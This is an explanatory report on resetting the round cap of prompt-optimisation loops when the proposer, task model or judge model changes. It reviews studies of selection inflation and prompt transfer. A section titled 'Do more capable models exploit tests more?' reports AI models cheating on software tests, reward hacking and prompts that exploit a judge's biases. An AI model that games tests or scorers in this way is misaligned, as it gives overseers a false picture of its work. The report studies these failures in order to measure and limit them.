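Hu and Tang reran their loops with that larger proposer but kept the same scorer and 1.5-billion-parameter task model. The table gives the results after 20 rounds, in percentage points.

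| Task and selection items | Gain, 1.5B proposer | Inflation, 1.5B proposer | Gain, 14B proposer | Inflation, 14B proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 16 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 22.3 |
| TREC, 256 | 24.2 | 1.4 | 32.8 | −0.8 |
| Banking77, 16 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −2.3 | 13.7 |
| Banking77, 256 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K, 16 | 1.5 | 19.6 | −3.3 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K, 256 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

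On TREC, the larger proposer found much better prompts, and found them earlier. Its first round brought 70 to 78% of the final gain, compared with 38 to 54% when the Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own prompts. After the first round, the larger proposer's rewrites were almost as likely to do harm as the smaller model's. A cap that suited the smaller proposer would be too loose for the larger one, because the later rounds add less. Inflation hardly changed, apart from differences that could be due to chance (five runs per row with the larger proposer and eight with the smaller). On the other two tasks, the larger proposer did not clearly help.

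Other optimisers also tend to do better with a stronger proposer. *C-MOP* (2026) tests its optimiser with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct as the task model. On Liar, a set of political statements to fact-check, accuracy rose from 40.92% to 58.24% when the task model rewrote its own prompt, and to 64.46% when a version trained to reason at length did the rewriting. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the corresponding figures were 81.65%, 83.52% and 86.24%.

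*ESPO* (2026) tests a change in the other direction. The researchers kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the task model but switched the proposer from Sonnet to the weaker Qwen2.5-32B, and accuracy fell for all four optimisers that use a language model to write prompts. On HotpotQA, GEPA still improved on the default prompt (38.2% against 25.8%), but MIPROv2 and an optimiser called COPRO fell below 13%.

The default prompt in these tests was unusually poor. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 23.2% of MMLU's four-option questions correctly, less than the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the improvement on MMLU probably came from fixing the answer format, so the results may not apply to a prompt that already works.

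The optimiser also affects how much a stronger proposer helps. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) compares its method, RPT, with a rival method, ACE. RPT had the best overall results with GPT-5 as the proposer, the two were nearly tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ACE was ahead with smaller proposers. RPT's proposer has a harder task because it must use earlier revisions and diagnostic feedback to work out which failures remain.

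None of these experiments counted how often each proposer wrote an exploit. A stronger model may read a judge's criticism better, which could help it find both real faults and the judge's preferences. The company can't tell from higher accuracy on fixed-answer tasks which of these two abilities will improve more.

### A new task model

Larger task models may have less to gain from rewording. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran EvoPrompt for four rounds on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On SST-5, a task of sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment, accuracy rose by 12% for the smallest of these models and 5.9% for the largest. It rose by 1.1% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

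These increases are apparently relative, because DeepSeek V3's 1.1% was a rise from 56.0% to 56.6%, or three more correct answers out of 500. The other datasets showed a similar trend. Zhou and colleagues also tried two other optimisers on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the average gains across the three methods were between 0.8% and 2.8% on every dataset.

The study is good evidence that small changes in wording affect larger models of this type less than smaller ones. EvoPrompt mostly replaced words with synonyms and made short instructions slightly more specific. It didn't write the long sets of rules that GEPA often produces. Zhou and colleagues didn't test models trained to reason. They compared final results after four rounds, so the study doesn't show how the gain per round changes with model size.

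Work on newer models doesn't show a steady decline. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight task models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the proposer. Each search started from the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move in a chess puzzle. The table shows accuracy on 559 test puzzles, averaged over three runs.

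| Task model | Seed | Worst optimiser | Best optimiser | Any significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.9% | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 7.7% | 9.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 8.2% | 10.4% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.6% | 12.3% | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.3% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 27.0% | 33.9% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 23.2% | 31.7% (seed returned) | No |
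| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 28.9% | 32.7% | No |

The two models with the highest seed scores did not gain significantly, but neither did the weakest model, and the third strongest gained the most. For GPT-5.6 Luna, two optimisers returned the seed and the other four lowered accuracy, one by 8.5 points. The best result for each model is somewhat too high because it is the highest of five or six test scores. The models differ in developer, training and reasoning settings as well as strength, so this comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the Qwen2.5 comparison did.

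A model's room for improvement probably matters more than its size alone. *GFlowPO* (2026) tests GPT-4.1 on six BBH tasks, chosen because the model's scores on them were not already close to perfect. GEPA raised its average accuracy from 71.2% to 76.8%, and the paper's own optimiser raised it to 77.5%. In Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-4B already answered 95% of the questions correctly, which left almost no room for improvement. With 16 validation items, GEPA still measured an improvement of 6.2 points for prompts that were really 0.9 points worse on average.

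A stronger task model can therefore make an old cap too loose even when no rewrite exploits the score, because useful rewrites become rare but the search can still pick ones that score well by chance. A cap can also be too loose when a single rewrite brings all of the gain, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B on two other tasks.

The effect of later rewrites can also differ greatly between models. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items, later rewrites on Banking77 lowered accuracy by an average of 10.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points with the 7-billion-parameter one. Each model both wrote the prompts and carried out the task. But when Hu and Tang repeated the smaller model's runs with different software and compressed weights, the average loss was 1.9 points. Each figure comes from one or two runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

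### Moving an old prompt to a new model

When the company replaces its task model, it also has to decide whether to keep the prompt it optimised for the old one. Lesort and colleagues tested selected prompts, unchanged, on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

A large gain on the original model didn't predict a gain on other models. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a system that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimiser achieved on that model directly. Lesort and colleagues picked each prompt for its best single result on the same test puzzles, so the gains on the original models are partly luck. This would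 make some losses in transfer look larger than they are.

Other tests range from clear benefit to slight harm. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) applied ten prompts that a search had found for Qwen3-1.7B to two much larger Qwen3 models, and all six measures of the diversity and novelty of their writing improved. Prompts found for Llama and Mistral models worked less well on Qwen3-1.7B than its own prompts did, producing 64 to 67% of the diversity gain and 79 to 83% of the novelty gain. Prompts may transfer better within a model family, but the test covered only one dataset and one search per original model.

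*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) also reports successful transfer between models that answer questions about images. On Qwen3.5-4B, prompts transferred from three other models beat a TextGrad prompt written for Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The best prompt was one written for Qwen3.5-4B by the optimiser that produced the transferred prompts. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, though by less, and a few did worse than the initial prompt.

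Two studies give more reason for caution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another and found that moving a prompt to a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *APO-DD* (2026) optimises prompts that separate the overlapping conversations in a group chat. One type of prompt consistently improved results with Qwen3.5-9B but mostly did worse than the seed prompt with Gemma-4-12B.

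Since an old prompt can score below the seed, the company should test both before it starts another search. These experiments compare useful gains and don't cover exploits. If the old prompt tells the model to use a phrase that the judge overrates, a new task model that follows the instruction will probably still use it, and the same judge will still reward it. The new search would then start from a prompt that already exploits the judge's error.

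### A new scorer

A larger or newer judge isn't necessarily harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to gain reward without deserving it. On average, each model scored the good response higher in 68 to 84% of pairs. Every model did poorly on at least one type of alteration, and a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types. When the alteration removed cautious wording, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs.

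Replacing the judge may therefore remove one weakness and introduce another. If a new judge ignores candidate B's opening phrase but rewards replies that sound certain, the search could exploit that preference, and the company can't predict how soon from its experience with the old judge. The two judges' scores aren't comparable either, so a rule that stops at a 90% pass rate would need a new target.

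A noisier judge would also increase selection inflation. If random variation in its scores doubled the variance term $v_{cc}$ in the earlier 16-ticket example, Hu and Tang's formula would give a first-round overstatement of 7.9 points instead of 5.4.

No published experiment seems to have replaced the judge in a prompt-search loop and measured how the best stopping point moves. Of the three changes, this one makes an old cap hardest to justify, because the new judge can change both what the search optimizes for and how the company measures its success.

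### Do more capable models exploit tests more?

Yin and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), as evidence that reward hacking, or exploiting a faulty score, gets worse as agents become more capable. That paper predates all the models compared below, so it can't settle whether the same is true of them.

The newer evidence comes from studies of models that cheat, or could cheat, while carrying out a task, not from prompt-search experiments. In a prompt loop, an exploit can spread without deliberate cheating, because the loop keeps whatever the judge scores highly. The studies are relevant mainly because a task model might get around the tests itself, as some of Wahi's agents did by reading stored answers, and because a proposer that understands tests well might write more exploits.

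METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model tested with the same agent software. METR was trying to estimate the length of the software tasks the model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR didn't consider any of these values reliable. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.

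*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) finds that rates of confirmed cheating generally rose with successive model releases, though not at every step. Of 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in at least one attempt on 12 (24%) and the later Claude Fable 5 on 36 (73%). Because the rates also depend on the opportunities to cheat in each task, and the tests did not standardise access to the network or to earlier versions of the code, the paper treats the rise as a description of these releases, not as a fixed property of the models.

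Other comparisons show the opposite trend or none. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much better coding agents do on visible tests than on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for more capable models, though even the strongest had one. *EvilGenie* (2025) finds less cheating among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but more by OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems. Its results don't rule out that stronger models cheat just as often on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

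Training may explain some of these differences better than general ability does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and used no exploits, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used them in 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, notes that DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, used them in only 0.6%. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale, because the studies measure different kinds of cheating.

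A model may still need some minimum ability to exploit an imperfect score. In one training environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) finds that a 1.5-billion-parameter model rarely exploited the reward and that cheating became common only in larger models. Above such a threshold, though, a model's record elsewhere is a poor guide to whether it will cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests models on 21 text games with planted weaknesses and finds that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

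In the old essay experiment too, human ratings fell at the end for GPT-3.5 but rose for the stronger GPT-4. The evidence doesn't support lowering the cap with every upgrade, or assuming that better models make the old cap safe. The company would have to measure the new combination on its own task.

### Resetting the cap

A company that changes one of its models could recalibrate the cap in five steps:

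1. Run the seed and the old prompt with the new models on the same held-out tickets, and have staff audit a random sample of the replies.
2. Start a long pilot search from the prompt with the better ratings.
3. Have the judge score each saved incumbent on the held-out tickets, to measure gain and inflation by round.
4. Have staff rate the incumbents' replies to the tickets from step 1.
5. Reset the cap from these ratings, and record the number of candidates and selection tickets as part of it.

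Suppose the company replaces its task model and gets these invented results.

| Prompt | Judge, selection tickets | Judge, held-out tickets | Staff, held-out tickets | Selection inflation | Scorer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 82% | 81% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| Old prompt | 84% | 83% | 72% | 1 | 11 |
| Pilot, round 1 | 87% | 85% | 84% | 2 | 1 |
| Pilot, round 3 | 89% | 86% | 85% | 3 | 1 |
| Pilot, round 9 | 93% | 90% | 77% | 3 | 13 |

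The judge scores the old prompt higher than the seed, but the staff rate it lower, so the pilot starts from the seed. By round 9, the search has found another exploit. The held-out score rises throughout, so the company would have kept a cap of at least nine rounds without the staff's ratings, but with them it would choose three. An audit of 400 tickets would usually detect the 8-point drop after round 3. The one-point difference between rounds 1 and 3 is too small to confirm, so a cap of one round would also be reasonable.

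The company can skip some of this work if it has changed only one part. With a new proposer, the old ratings of the seed and the old prompt remain valid, because the task model's replies haven't changed. With a new judge, the staff's ratings also remain valid, and the company only needs the new judge to score the saved replies. A new task model produces new replies, so the staff have to rate those. Any of these changes still requires a new pilot, because the search may reach different prompts.

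Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. The transfer studies compare old prompts with seed prompts on new models, and Hu and Tang measured held-out gain and inflation across rounds with several proposers and task models. Their 64-item audit also covered runs with the 14-billion-parameter proposer and with Qwen3.5-4B. But these tests used known answers instead of staff ratings. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure or shown that a cap from one pilot suits the next search.

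A single pilot run could be unreliable. The variation that Hu and Tang report for the small model on TREC implies that the final gain has a standard deviation between runs of about 8 points with 16 selection items and about 2 points with 256. A pilot should therefore use a large selection set, and preferably more than one run.

Their calibrated acceptance rule is a further warning. Its settings for GSM8K came from a single pilot run in which first rewrites did harm on average, and the loops that used the rule ended 5.7 points below greedy loops.

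The company should also rerun the seed prompt instead of relying on its old score. On GSM8K, the held-out accuracy of Hu and Tang's seed prompt varied between 61.0 and 64.3% across runs of the same model, because processing many requests together isn't exactly reproducible. A 3-point difference from last year's score could therefore appear even if the model hadn't changed.

Restarting from an old prompt that still works well also calls for a short cap. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompts with 16 validation items, the measured gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the measured gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains 0.8 and 1.9. The models hadn't changed in these runs, so there might be more to gain with a new task model.

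Until its pilot is finished, the company could cap the search at one round and have staff compare the result with the starting prompt. This suggestion is a judgement and has not been tested. If the company's models behave like the Qwen2.5 models on TREC, it would miss about half of the gain from the search during that time.
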